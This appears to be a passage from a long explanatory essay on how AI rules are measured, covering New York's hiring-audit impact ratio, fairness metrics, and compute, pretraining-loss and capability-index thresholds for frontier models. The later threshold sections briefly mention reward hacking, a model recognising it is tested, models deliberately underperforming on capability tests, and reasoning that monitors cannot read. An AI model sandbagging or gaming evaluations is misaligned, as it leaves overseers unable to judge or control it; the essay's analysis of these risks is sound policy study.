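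The position on discrimination is similar. The Act requires providers to look for and reduce biases in their data. A draft standard, prEN 18283, will define measures of bias. According to StandICT.eu's *prEN 18283 AI Concepts, measures and requirements for managing bias*, its scope includes bias "unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification", so companies have some say in what counts as bias. *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act*, a set of slides by Davenport, who convenes one of the committee's working groups, outlines such a standard and marks the part on measures of bias "help welcomed".

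### Two assumptions about metrics

*Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (Roth, Luz de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) argues that the Act relies on two unstated assumptions. The first is that every requirement has one or more metrics that can accurately measure whether a system meets it. The second is that a provider can adapt a system that fails a metric without making the system worse overall.

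Explainability is a hard case for the assumption that accurate metrics exist. *A Survey on Methods and Metrics for the Assessment of Explainability* (Sovrano, Sapienza and colleagues, 2021), which studied the Act when it was still a proposal, found five rival philosophical theories of explanation, each with its own kind of metric. Under one theory, an explanation describes a chain of causes and effects, while under another it corrects the listener's misunderstanding. A full printout of a model's calculations could score well under the first theory and badly under the second.

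Roth and colleagues may overstate how far the Act depends on metrics. The Act also requires risk management and human oversight, and its first harmonised standard is about management. But where a standard contains a metric, providers gain legal protection by passing, so they have a strong reason to improve that number.

They call the resulting danger *specification overfitting*. It occurs when improving a system's score on a specified metric, such as fairness or robustness, makes the system worse at its main task or on other specified metrics. Any of the Goodhart mechanisms can cause it.

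They searched major AI conferences and journals for papers from 2018 to mid-2023 to find out how researchers deal with the problem. They judged 442 relevant, selected the most cited from each year and field, and analysed 74. All 74 measured some property besides performance on the main task, and 62 also tried to improve it. Only 48 studied how the attempted improvement affected other metrics. Fifty-nine papers gave no advice on how developers should use the extra metric when building a system. Four left the decision to an expert, three suggested using the metric for debugging, and only one gave a concrete recommendation for getting a better system overall.

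The sample is small and now more than three years old, and highly cited papers may differ from the rest. It also covers only what researchers reported, so it can't be used to estimate how often specification overfitting happens. Still, a provider whose system fails a fairness test will find little guidance in this literature on how to fix it safely. Roth and colleagues point out that a small gain on common cases can hide a large loss on rare ones, so checking the average score on the main task may not be enough.

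### New York's impact ratio

New York City's rules for implementing Local Law 144 include a formula. The law, which the city has enforced since July 2023, covers software that scores or screens people for jobs and promotions. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results and notify candidates.

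The main figure is the *impact ratio*. For a tool that selects people, it is

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most-selected group

If a tool passes 50% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.6. Auditors calculate ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two. The law sets no passing mark, but readers often apply the *four-fifths rule* from 1978 US federal guidelines, which treats a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination. *AI auditing* (Birhane, Steed et al., 2024) mentions this rule as an example of a precise audit standard, in contrast to a vague list of AI principles.

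The federal guidelines treated four-fifths as a rule of thumb, because a ratio ignores sample size. If an employer hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.6, below four-fifths, but a fair lottery for the eight jobs would produce a gap at least that large about 65% of the time. If another employer hires 5,000 of 10,000 men and 4,200 of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.84, above four-fifths, but chance does not plausibly explain the gap.

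An employer can also raise the ratio without treating anyone more fairly, which is a form of specification overfitting with a single number. Suppose the tool that passes 50% of men and 30% of women gives each applicant a score, and the employer lowers the pass mark until 90% of men pass. If the scores follow normal distributions with equal spread, about 78% of women will pass too, and the ratio rises to 0.87. But women, who were 1.4 times as likely as men to fail, are now 2.2 times as likely. The tool also screens out far fewer people, so hiring managers make more of the decisions, and the audit doesn't cover those decisions.

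For tools that only produce scores, the city's auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median. This stops employers from choosing a convenient pass mark, but the median may not match how employers use the scores. If equal numbers of women and men apply and women score 0.2 standard deviations lower on average, the ratio of women's share to men's is 0.85 at the median. The ratio is about 0.66 for the top 5% of applicants, who might be the only ones interviewed.

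Few employers have posted any ratios. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. These figures do not show how many employers broke the law, because some used no such tool. Others could decide that theirs was outside the law, since the city's rules cover a tool only if its output outweighs every other factor or can overrule a human decision. An outsider cannot tell these cases from a violation, and Wright and colleagues coined the term "null compliance" for this situation.

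The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The department relied on complaints and had received two in about two years. Few complaints are to be expected, because rejected applicants seldom know that software was involved.

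The ratios that employers do post are probably better than average, because posting a poor one gives a rejected applicant evidence for a lawsuit, while the fine for a first violation is at most $500. Auditors also work for the companies they audit or for the tools' vendors. Birhane and colleagues class such auditors as internal even when a law calls them independent, and they found that only some AI audits lead to any accountability.

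### Which applicants to count together

An auditor also has to decide whose applications to put in the same calculation. Suppose an employer uses one tool for two jobs:

| | Men hired | Women hired | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job A | 80 of 100 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 1.0 |
| Job B | 2 of 20 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) | 1.0 |
| Both jobs | 82 of 120 (68%) | 26 of 120 (22%) | 0.32 |

Men and women have the same selection rate within each job, but the ratio of their pooled rates is far below 0.8 because most women applied for the job that nearly all applicants fail to get.

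Pooling can also hide discrimination. Suppose instead that job A hires 16 of 20 men and 40 of 100 women, while job B hires 10 of 100 men and 1 of 20 women. In each job, women are hired at half the rate of men. But the pooled rates are 22% for men and 34% for women, so the audit would show men as the disadvantaged group, with a ratio of 0.63. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox.

Calculating a separate ratio for each job can also miss a problem. In the first example, women may have applied for job B because the employer showed them advertisements only for that job. The ratio of 1.0 in each job would then be correct, but the pooled ratio of 0.32 would be a better sign of the problem. Auditors should separate the jobs to check whether the tool treats comparable applicants alike, but to check whether women can get the better jobs, they need the pooled ratio and the history of who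 saw which advertisement.

Calculating ratios separately for each job also makes the samples smaller. A company with 200 job titles may have only three applicants in some groups, and the ratios for those groups will mostly be noise. In New York, a vendor can have its tool audited on data pooled from many employers, and an employer may rely on that audit if it contributed data or has never used the tool before. The employer's own ratio could be much better or worse than the pooled one.

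### When fairness metrics conflict

The impact ratio does not measure whether the tool selected the right people. Other metrics do, but an employer usually cannot satisfy all of them, and Alexandra Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017) shows why.

Take a tool that passes or rejects job applicants, and suppose for now that everyone knows who is qualified. Its *precision* is the share of passed applicants who are qualified. Its *miss rate* is the share of qualified applicants it rejects, and its *false-positive rate* is the share of unqualified applicants it passes. The *base rate*, p, is the share of the group's applicants who are qualified. The four are linked by an identity:

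false-positive rate = p / (1 − p) × (1 − precision) / precision × (1 − miss rate)

The identity follows from counting. Among N applicants, the tool passes pN(1 − miss rate) qualified ones. For each of them, it passes on average (1 − precision) / precision unqualified ones. The false-positive rate is the number of unqualified applicants who pass divided by the number of all unqualified applicants, (1 − p)N.

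If two groups have different base rates, equal precision and equal miss rates force the false-positive rates apart. With 1,000 applicants in each group:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants (base rate) | 500 (50%) | 200 (20%) |
| Qualified and passed | 400 | 160 |
| Unqualified and passed | 100 | 40 |
| Precision | 80% | 80% |
| Miss rate | 20% | 20% |
| False-positive rate | 100 of 500 (20%) | 40 of 800 (5%) |
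| Selection rate | 50% | 20% |

An unqualified applicant from group 1 is four times as likely to pass as one from group 2. To lower the pass rate for unqualified applicants in group 1 to 5% without changing the group's precision, the tool could pass only 25 unqualified and 100 qualified applicants from that group, and its miss rate there would be 80%. The impact ratio for group 2 is 0.4. To raise it to 0.8 without changing the results for group 1, the tool would have to pass 400 applicants from group 2. At most 200 of them could be qualified, so the precision for that group could be no higher than 50%.

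Better engineering can reduce all these errors, but the conflict remains unless the base rates are equal or the tool never passes an unqualified applicant. Roth and colleagues cite a related impossibility proof by Kleinberg and colleagues, and note that the metrics conflict because they express different ideas of fairness.

The best-known dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among defendants who were not rearrested, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as higher-risk. The tool's maker replied that defendants with high scores were rearrested at about the same rate in both groups. Both claims could be true because the groups' overall recorded rearrest rates differed.

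The base rate depends on how "qualified" is measured, and it might mean only that past managers gave similar people good ratings. If managers underrated group 2, its true base rate is higher than 20%, and a tool with equal precision according to the records rejects more good applicants from that group than the records show. The impact ratio doesn't use those ratings, which is an advantage if they are biased, but if they are accurate, the ratio can make a real difference in qualifications look like discrimination by the tool. A legislature that picks one metric is therefore also deciding how much to trust the records.

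### When nobody recorded race

All these calculations need to know each person's group. Employers and lenders often don't, because people decline to answer or the law discourages asking. Analysts in the United States sometimes infer race from surname and address, using a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. They start with census figures on the racial make-up of people with that surname, then adjust them for where the person lives:

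P(race | surname, area) ∝ P(race | surname) × P(area | race)

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname are white and 40% are Black. The applicant's neighbourhood is home to 1 in 10,000 of the country's white people and 4 in 10,000 of its Black people. The weights are 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 and 0.4 × 4 = 1.6, so the probability that the applicant is Black is 1.6/2.2, or 73%. The formula assumes that among people of the same race, surname and neighbourhood are unrelated.

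An auditor who assigns everyone to their most likely group will misclassify some people, which can bias the impact ratio in either direction. Suppose each of two groups has 1,000 applicants and the method misclassifies 200 from each.

If the errors are unrelated to who gets the job, they make the groups' selection rates look closer than they are. Suppose the true rates are 50% and 36%, a ratio of 0.72. The first inferred group contains 800 people selected at 50% and 200 selected at 36%, for an average of 47.2%. The second inferred group averages 38.8%. The estimated ratio is 0.82, so the employer appears to satisfy the four-fifths rule.

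Errors in inferring applicants' race can exaggerate the difference in selection rates if they are related to who gets the job. Suppose an employer selects 60% of applicants from one district and 40% from another, whatever their race, and the auditor infers race from the district alone. Of the 1,000 applicants in each racial group, 800 live in the district the auditor associates with that group and 200 live in the other. The true selection rates are then 56% and 44%, a ratio of 0.79, but the auditor calculates 60% and 40%, a ratio of 0.67.

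In *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2019), Chen and colleagues found that assigning people in mortgage application data to their most likely race generally overstated the racial disparity. The size of the overstatement varied greatly with the probability threshold for assigning someone to a race. Splitting each person across races by probability, for example as 73% Black and 27% white, avoids the threshold but tended to understate the disparity.

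New York's guidance does not allow inferred data in a bias audit. Auditors leave out applicants whose group is unknown and report how many there were. Leaving them out introduces a different bias if the people who decline to answer fare differently from the rest. According to the Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2026), the AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data to detect and correct bias, in exceptional cases and under strict safeguards. An auditor with that permission could ask a random sample of applicants for their race and use the answers to correct the inferred figures, much as the hospital corrected its model's labels with a sample of charts.

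### The case for a simple legal metric

An impact ratio can go wrong in many ways, but it has practical advantages over leaving the judgment to experts who can study each system in full. It is easy to calculate because it needs only counts that an employer should already have. Every employer calculates it the same way, so a journalist or a job applicant can compare two employers' ratios. An inspector can recompute it in minutes, and an employer who hides or falsifies it has broken a clear rule. A duty to be "appropriately fair" gives the inspector much less to check, and a company with good lawyers can defend almost any choice of metric.

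The objection to a simple metric is that it can be clear but wrong. New York's metric omits age and disability, depends on how auditors group the jobs, and does not measure whether the tool rejects qualified people. It also gives employers a figure to improve, and a good figure may reassure people who have reason to complain.

The main failures of New York's law came before anyone looked at a ratio, when employers decided that the law did not apply to them and the city did not check. A more sophisticated metric would have failed in the same way, so New York's experience does not settle the argument. The EU has the opposite problem, with a wide legal duty and an enforcement system but, so far, no agreed measure of accuracy or bias.

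Much of the trouble with a crude ratio comes from treating it as a final judgment. Under the 1978 federal guidelines, an employer with a low ratio could still show that its test predicted performance in the job. When the ratio is used this way, a false alarm leads to an investigation rather than a finding against the employer. Random checks of employers with good ratios would catch some of the cases the metric misses. Employers could also publish the counts for each job along with the ratio, so that anyone who thought the auditor had grouped the applicants badly could add them up differently.

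## Setting the thresholds that trigger oversight

A low impact ratio can start an investigation because the hiring has already happened and the employer has the counts. Regulators of the most capable AI models want to act earlier, before a model helps someone build a weapon or escapes its developer's control. They cannot observe how dangerous a model is to the public, so they pick a proxy and a *threshold*, the value of the proxy at which a duty, a review or a halt begins.

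A good threshold proxy passes four tests. Developers can work it out before the risk appears, ideally before they train the model. An inspector can check it easily. Developers cannot change it without also changing how dangerous the model is. Finally, models above the threshold are more dangerous than those below it. Lawmakers and AI companies have mostly considered four candidates: the amount of computation used in training, pretraining loss, an index of capabilities, and the developer's size or spending.

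### Counting the computation

The usual unit of training compute is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as an addition or a multiplication. A language model reads text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, each of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) takes part in about one multiplication and one addition, so reading a token costs about two operations per parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about four more. This gives a simple estimate:

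training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 3.6×10²⁵ FLOP. Meta reported using 3.8×10²⁵ FLOP to train Llama 3.1 405B, which is nearly the same size.

Many newer models use only some of their parameters for each token, and only those count toward the estimate of training compute. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. It trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so the formula gives 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP. Using all 671 billion parameters would give a figure 18 times too high.

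An inspector can make a second estimate from the hardware. If 20,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second run at 40% of that speed for 60 days, they perform about 4.1×10²⁵ operations. Chip purchases, cloud contracts and electricity bills leave records outside the developer's control, so the inspector can question the developer about a large mismatch between the two estimates. Developers can make both estimates from the training plan, before the run begins.

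### Where the law draws the line

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing this threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must then test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

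Providers can rebut the presumption by arguing that a model above the threshold has unusual features that make it safe enough, and the Commission decides whether to accept the argument. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from its scientific panel. It considers evidence such as benchmark results, the training data and the number of users. The Commission can change the figure as technology develops, but it kept 10²⁵ when it issued guidelines on these rules in July 2025.

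California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, a figure used in a 2023 US executive order. SB 53 counts compute from later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as from the original training run. It has no procedure for rebutting the classification of a model above the threshold or for designating a model below it. From 2027, a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

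The European design uses compute as evidence of danger, while the American design uses it to define what the law covers. The American design is simpler to apply, but it doesn't cover a dangerous model whose compute falls below the threshold.

### A first filter that lets more through each year

In 2024, the AI governance researchers Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argued for compute thresholds. More compute has generally produced more capable models, developers can measure it before and during training, and outsiders can verify it. Small companies and universities also avoid the paperwork because they can't afford to reach a high threshold. Heim and Koessler recommended using compute only as an initial filter to pick out models for closer examination, not to decide which safety measures a model needs.

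Sara Hooker, a machine-learning researcher, argued the same year that the relationship between compute and risk was too uncertain and changed too fast to support fixed thresholds. Better data and algorithms let small models overtake larger ones, and a model can gain ability after training by spending longer on each answer. She suggested adjusting thresholds as the field changes and using other measures of risk alongside them. Caputo (2025) likewise warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws on frontier AI largely assume greater capability comes from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to models that reason at length.

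The two models above support Hooker's point. Llama 3.1 405B is over the EU threshold, while DeepSeek-V3 used only a third of the compute needed to reach it. Yet on Epoch AI's index of general capability, described below, the Llama model scores 127.7 and the March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3, released only eight months later, scores 136.5.

If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about 1.1×10²⁵ in two years and 3.7×10²⁴ in three. At that rate, lowering a threshold by a factor of ten offsets about two years of such improvement.

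On 4 December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP in training, including some that advanced the frontier. Some had used far less. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, adds that Anthropic had called the 10²⁶ threshold a starting point when it backed SB 53, and that since June 2026 it has proposed 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

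Because of the word "most", the statement is consistent with the largest Claude models exceeding 10²⁶, as Vladimir Nesov points out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). One such model would be enough to make Anthropic a frontier developer under California law. But some of the law's duties, such as publishing a report when a model is released, apply to each frontier model separately, so they would not apply to smaller Claude models. The original post also raises a broader concern about international agreements, which is that if a leading model needs so little compute, a country could train one on a cluster too small for inspectors to watch.

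Developers can also deliberately keep the count down, for example through *distillation*, in which a large "teacher" model writes training text for a smaller "student". A student trained with 8×10²⁴ FLOP is under the EU threshold if only its own training is counted. If a teacher with a trillion active parameters wrote 5 trillion tokens for it, at two operations per parameter per token, generating that text took another 10²⁵ FLOP. The EU includes computation spent generating synthetic training data, so the student's total is 1.8×10²⁵ FLOP, which is over the threshold. SB 53's definition does not mention synthetic data.

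A regulator can check for this kind of avoidance simply by looking for a cluster just below the threshold. France, for example, has unusually many companies with 49 employees because a number of its labour rules begin at 50. If many models used 9×10²⁴ FLOP and few used 11×10²⁴, a regulator could reasonably suspect that developers were staying below the threshold on purpose.

### A limit on pretraining loss

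In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge amount of text. *Pretraining loss* measures how badly it does this on text that developers kept out of training. For each token, the tester takes the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. The loss is the average of these values. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.69. Its *perplexity*, e raised to the power of the loss, would be 2, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens each time.

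Loss has an advantage over compute as a proxy, because a better algorithm or better data lowers the loss even if the amount of computation stays the same. Developers can also forecast it. Weng (2026), in *Scaling Laws, Carefully*, explains that loss falls predictably as the model, the data and the compute grow. A common form of the relationship is

loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and developers estimate the other symbols from smaller runs. E is the part of the text that no model could predict, however large.

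On 22 November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5 and proposed using this measure to pace AI development. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most AI methods harness an intelligence that comes from a simpler process, training a better predictor of text. He calls for "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements" (quoted in David Manheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a definite milestone, such as a successor to today's method of reading a model's written reasoning.

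Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale, although he does not know what they will be. The main advantage of a loss limit is that it could stop development before an unexpected ability appears, whereas a benchmark can test only for dangers that somebody has thought of.

He also acknowledged four problems, summarised in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026). Losses are hard to compare between companies. A loss does not correspond to any particular test result that would call for action. It does not reflect progress made outside pretraining. Finally, nobody knows the lowest possible loss.

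*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analyses OpenAI's numbers for METR. The data cover 13 models, all tested on the same held-out text from OpenAI's codebase. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

OpenAI's strongest internal model in November had a loss of 0.732. If loss keeps falling at the faster rate of 0.156 a year, the model's successors will reach the limit of 0.70 in about two and a half months, compared with about 17 months at the old rate.

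The bend in the curve may not be as sharp as it looks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that OpenAI describes its held-out dataset as small, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the bend is an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible. The dataset also comes entirely from a codebase, so a model trained on more code might improve more on this dataset than it does in general.

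### The same text cut into different tokens

Manheim, who co-wrote the classification of Goodhart effects used earlier, noticed a problem with the proposal. Loss is averaged per token, and companies divide text into tokens differently. Anthropic's *tokeniser*, the program that divides the text, produces many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the average loss.

Suppose two companies' models predict a passage equally well, with the logarithms for the whole passage adding up to 900 for each. The first company's tokeniser divides the passage into 1,000 tokens and the second's into 1,300.

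| | Total for the passage | Tokens | Loss per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 900 | 1,000 | 0.90 |
| Second company | 900 | 1,300 | 0.69 |

With a limit of 0.70 per token, the second company would have to stop and the first could continue. The usual fix is to divide by the number of characters or bytes, which is the same for both companies. OpenAI employees quickly replied that the adjustment was not hard and that OpenAI had not made a specific proposal. Manheim's complaint was partly about good faith, since he thought a company proposing a common rule should not leave its competitors to explain why the rule was unfair to them.

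Companies would also need to measure loss on the same text. Anthropic's published losses range from 0.313 for Claude 1 to 0.225 for its best internal model, and OpenAI's recent ones are above 0.7, but this gap does not show that Anthropic's models predict text better. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily build a shared dataset.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed OpenAI's data, published Anthropic's own loss curve in return, and called loss an excellent research tool. He also considered loss a far better guide to capability than compute, and thought a developer might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10²⁶ FLOP in one run. But he saw three drawbacks to using loss as a limit.

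The first is that loss does not measure what models gain from reinforcement learning, which comes after pretraining. The next table shows losses and scores from Kaplan's article, as reported in Chinese in 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The scores come from Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's index. As a check, the last column gives Epoch AI's own public scores, with uncertainty intervals.

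| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's score | Epoch AI's public score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 | 128.3 (117.9 to 130.6) |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 | 142.3 (139.9 to 143.8) |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 | 137.2 (131.4 to 139.3) |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 | 146.8 (143.9 to 148.9) |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores about 15 points higher because of reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, so a loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Epoch AI's figures also rank o3 above GPT-4.5, with intervals that do not overlap, so the result does not depend on Anthropic's scoring method. Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also all have a loss of about 0.279, but their scores rise from 130 to 132.9 and then 140.5.

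Pachocki had already listed this blind spot, and he would also base his limits on "other measurements". Kaplan's numbers show how large the blind spot is, so a limit based on loss alone is hard to defend.

The second drawback Kaplan describes is that developers could easily make the loss look worse to avoid oversight, whereas people game most proxies by raising the score. Customers never see the pretraining loss, so a company loses no sales if it gets worse. Kaplan mentions changing how the learning rate falls at the end of training or adding other training objectives, which could raise the loss without making the finished product weaker. Larsen and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it gives some correct tokens a probability of zero.

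In a subtler version, a model would give the correct token 1/150 of the probability it should on one token in every 100. This would raise its average loss by about 0.05, enough to hide about four months of improvement at the recent rate of progress. Larsen and colleagues want technical auditors to read the training code and data, and perhaps to train the model briefly to bring out abilities that a company has hidden. They admit that the line between gaming and legitimate research could be unclear, for instance if a company stopped training models to predict the next token.

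The third drawback is that companies unable to improve pretraining would, Kaplan expects, apply much more reinforcement learning to smaller models, which he considers riskier. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and a badly designed reward in even one of them can teach a model to chase scores. As evidence, he gives misalignment scores from an automated audit of four models that were trained further at the same time after pretraining. The scores, where lower is better, fall as the pretrained model gets larger and stronger: 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

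The evidence covers only four models, and Kaplan calls it preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, which could lower its score without making it safer in use. On the other side, OpenAI has found that models with lower loss can do more without writing out their reasoning, which gives people less to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but replies that the models used as monitors improve as well. His third argument is therefore a stronger reason to limit reinforcement learning along with pretraining than to leave pretraining unrestricted.

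### Qualified support for a loss limit

Larsen and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, considered the simplest version of Pachocki's idea, in which companies agree that for some months they won't train models with a lower loss. They think this would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down. They argue that such a limit is incomplete because it misses some kinds of progress, but that it does harm only if it takes the place of something better. They would want a third party to judge compliance, which the proposal does not provide.

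They are more worried about *overhang*, meaning progress that builds up unused. Researchers could keep finding better training methods while the limit held. If the limit lasted six months and progress continued at the underlying rate of 0.156 a year, companies would have an unused improvement of nearly 0.08, more than twice the distance from OpenAI's internal model to 0.70. A company that broke the agreement, or a thief who stole the methods, could make that whole improvement at once. Larsen and colleagues would therefore limit research on pretraining algorithms too. They also think that existing pretrained models may already be good enough to become superhuman AI researchers with further training, and a loss limit would not prevent that.

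### How a capability index works

Kaplan would rather base a limit on what the finished model can do. No single benchmark is enough, because each eventually becomes too easy to tell the best models apart. An index combines many benchmarks.

*Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a technical summary, explains that Epoch AI's index uses *item response theory*, a method that also lets examiners compare students who sat different papers. Each model m has one ability, C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty, D, and a slope, k, which sets how sharply scores rise with ability. The expected score is

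score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(C − D)))

A computer then searches for the abilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the known scores at once. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1, a model with an ability of 130 should score 27%, one with 140 should score 50%, and one with 150 should score 73%. No model needs a score on every benchmark, because models with scores on both an old benchmark and a new one link the two. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI set them by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

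The method assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Suppose a biology benchmark and a coding benchmark both have a difficulty of 140 and a slope of 0.1. One model scores 88% in biology and 50% in coding, and another scores the reverse. Both models get the same index, but a regulator worried about biological weapons should care much more about the first. The index also inherits every weakness of the benchmarks, including leaked questions and poor elicitation. It also needs hard tests to separate strong models. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 130, models with indexes of 170 and 180 would score 98.2% and 99.3%, a gap that a few faulty questions could hide.

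Uncertainty matters more once a law depends on a model's score. At the end of 2025, a threshold of 152 on Epoch AI's index would have covered three models: Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.2. The uncertainty intervals for all three extended below 152, so a developer could have challenged each decision. Barry's *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* describes a newer version of the index with better-justified uncertainty estimates. A legislature that adopts an index would need to specify the version, because a change of method could otherwise move a model across the threshold.

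Someone also has to choose the test conditions. 机器之心 notes that Anthropic tested Claude in its best internal configuration and OpenAI's models in their public configurations. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 179.4 and GPT-6.2 Astra scored 176.4, and some of that gap may come from the difference in configuration.

As Kaplan points out, an index is harder to game than loss in one respect. A company that wants a low score has to make its product worse or lie about the results, and an auditor has a fair chance of catching a lie. But the model itself might deliberately underperform if it recognises the test. Another drawback is that a developer can measure an index only after the model exists.

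The index and the loss have also shown progress speeding up at different times. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, roughly when companies turned to reasoning models, yet OpenAI's loss hardly moved for nearly two more years. When the loss did begin to fall quickly, in 2026, the index did not speed up to the same degree, according to 机器之心's account of METR's analysis. So a limit on one can't be expected to stay equivalent to a limit on the other.

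### Revenue and spending

The last candidate measures the developer instead of the model. California's SB 53 places its heaviest duties on *large* frontier developers, which have trained a model over the compute line and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it, applied instead to developers that had spent over $100 million on compute for frontier models. The governor later agreed changes that brought it closer to SB 53.

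A trigger based on the developer's size can use company accounts, which exist before a model does and which accountants already audit. A rule about affiliates stops a company from hiding its size in a subsidiary. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, who argued in 2025 for triggers based on the developer, noted that the duties can also cover everything a company does, such as its security and its use of unreleased models. Such a trigger would cover a Claude model trained with 5×10²⁵ FLOP because Anthropic made it.

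A company's size is almost useless for judging how dangerous a particular model is. A start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells nothing has no revenue, so it would be exempt from California's heaviest duties however capable its model was. A trigger based on total spending on AI research would cover that start-up, but it would also cover a large company that spends as much on recommending films. A size trigger works best for deciding which companies can afford to comply with a duty, and regulators need a second trigger, based on the model, to decide where the duty is worth imposing.

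Judged by the four tests, each candidate has a different weakness:

| Proxy | Known early | Cheap to verify | Hard to game | Sorts by danger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes, from the training plan | Yes, from chip and cloud records | Partly; distillation lowers the count | Roughly, and less well each year |
| Pretraining loss | Forecast before training, measured before reinforcement learning | Needs shared text and access to the model | No; a worse loss costs the developer little | Misses gains from reinforcement learning |
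| Capability index | No, only once the model exists | Needs many tests and equal conditions | Fairly, unless the model holds back | Best for general ability, poor for a specific danger |
| Size or spending | Yes | Yes, from audited accounts | Fairly, with a rule on affiliates | Hardly at all |

### False alarms, misses and combined triggers

Where to set a threshold depends on what happens to the models that cross it. In an invented example, developers release 100 models in a year, and 10 are dangerous. A threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP covers eight models, including five of the dangerous ones. A threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP covers 40, including nine of the dangerous ones. The lower threshold avoids four misses but adds 28 false alarms, so it is the better choice if one miss is worse than seven false alarms.

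If crossing the threshold triggers a test report that costs $1 million, seven false alarms cost $7 million, and almost any serious accident would be worse. If it triggers a halt that costs $200 million, the same seven cost $1.4 billion, and it is less clear that an accident would be worse. This favours a low threshold for light duties, such as notification and testing, and requiring much stronger evidence for a halt.

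Regulators can also combine proxies. For example, two triggers might each miss 20% of dangerous models and flag 10% of harmless ones, with independent errors. If either trigger is enough to prompt oversight, the pair misses only 4% of the dangerous models but flags 19% of the harmless ones. If both are required, the pair flags only 1% of the harmless models but misses 36% of the dangerous ones.

Combining thresholds again relies on the weak assumption that they fail independently. A small pretrained model that gets most of its ability from efficient reinforcement learning may use too little compute and have too high a pretraining loss to trigger either threshold, so adding a loss limit to a compute threshold would do little to catch it. A capability index or a size trigger would help more, since each fails for different reasons.

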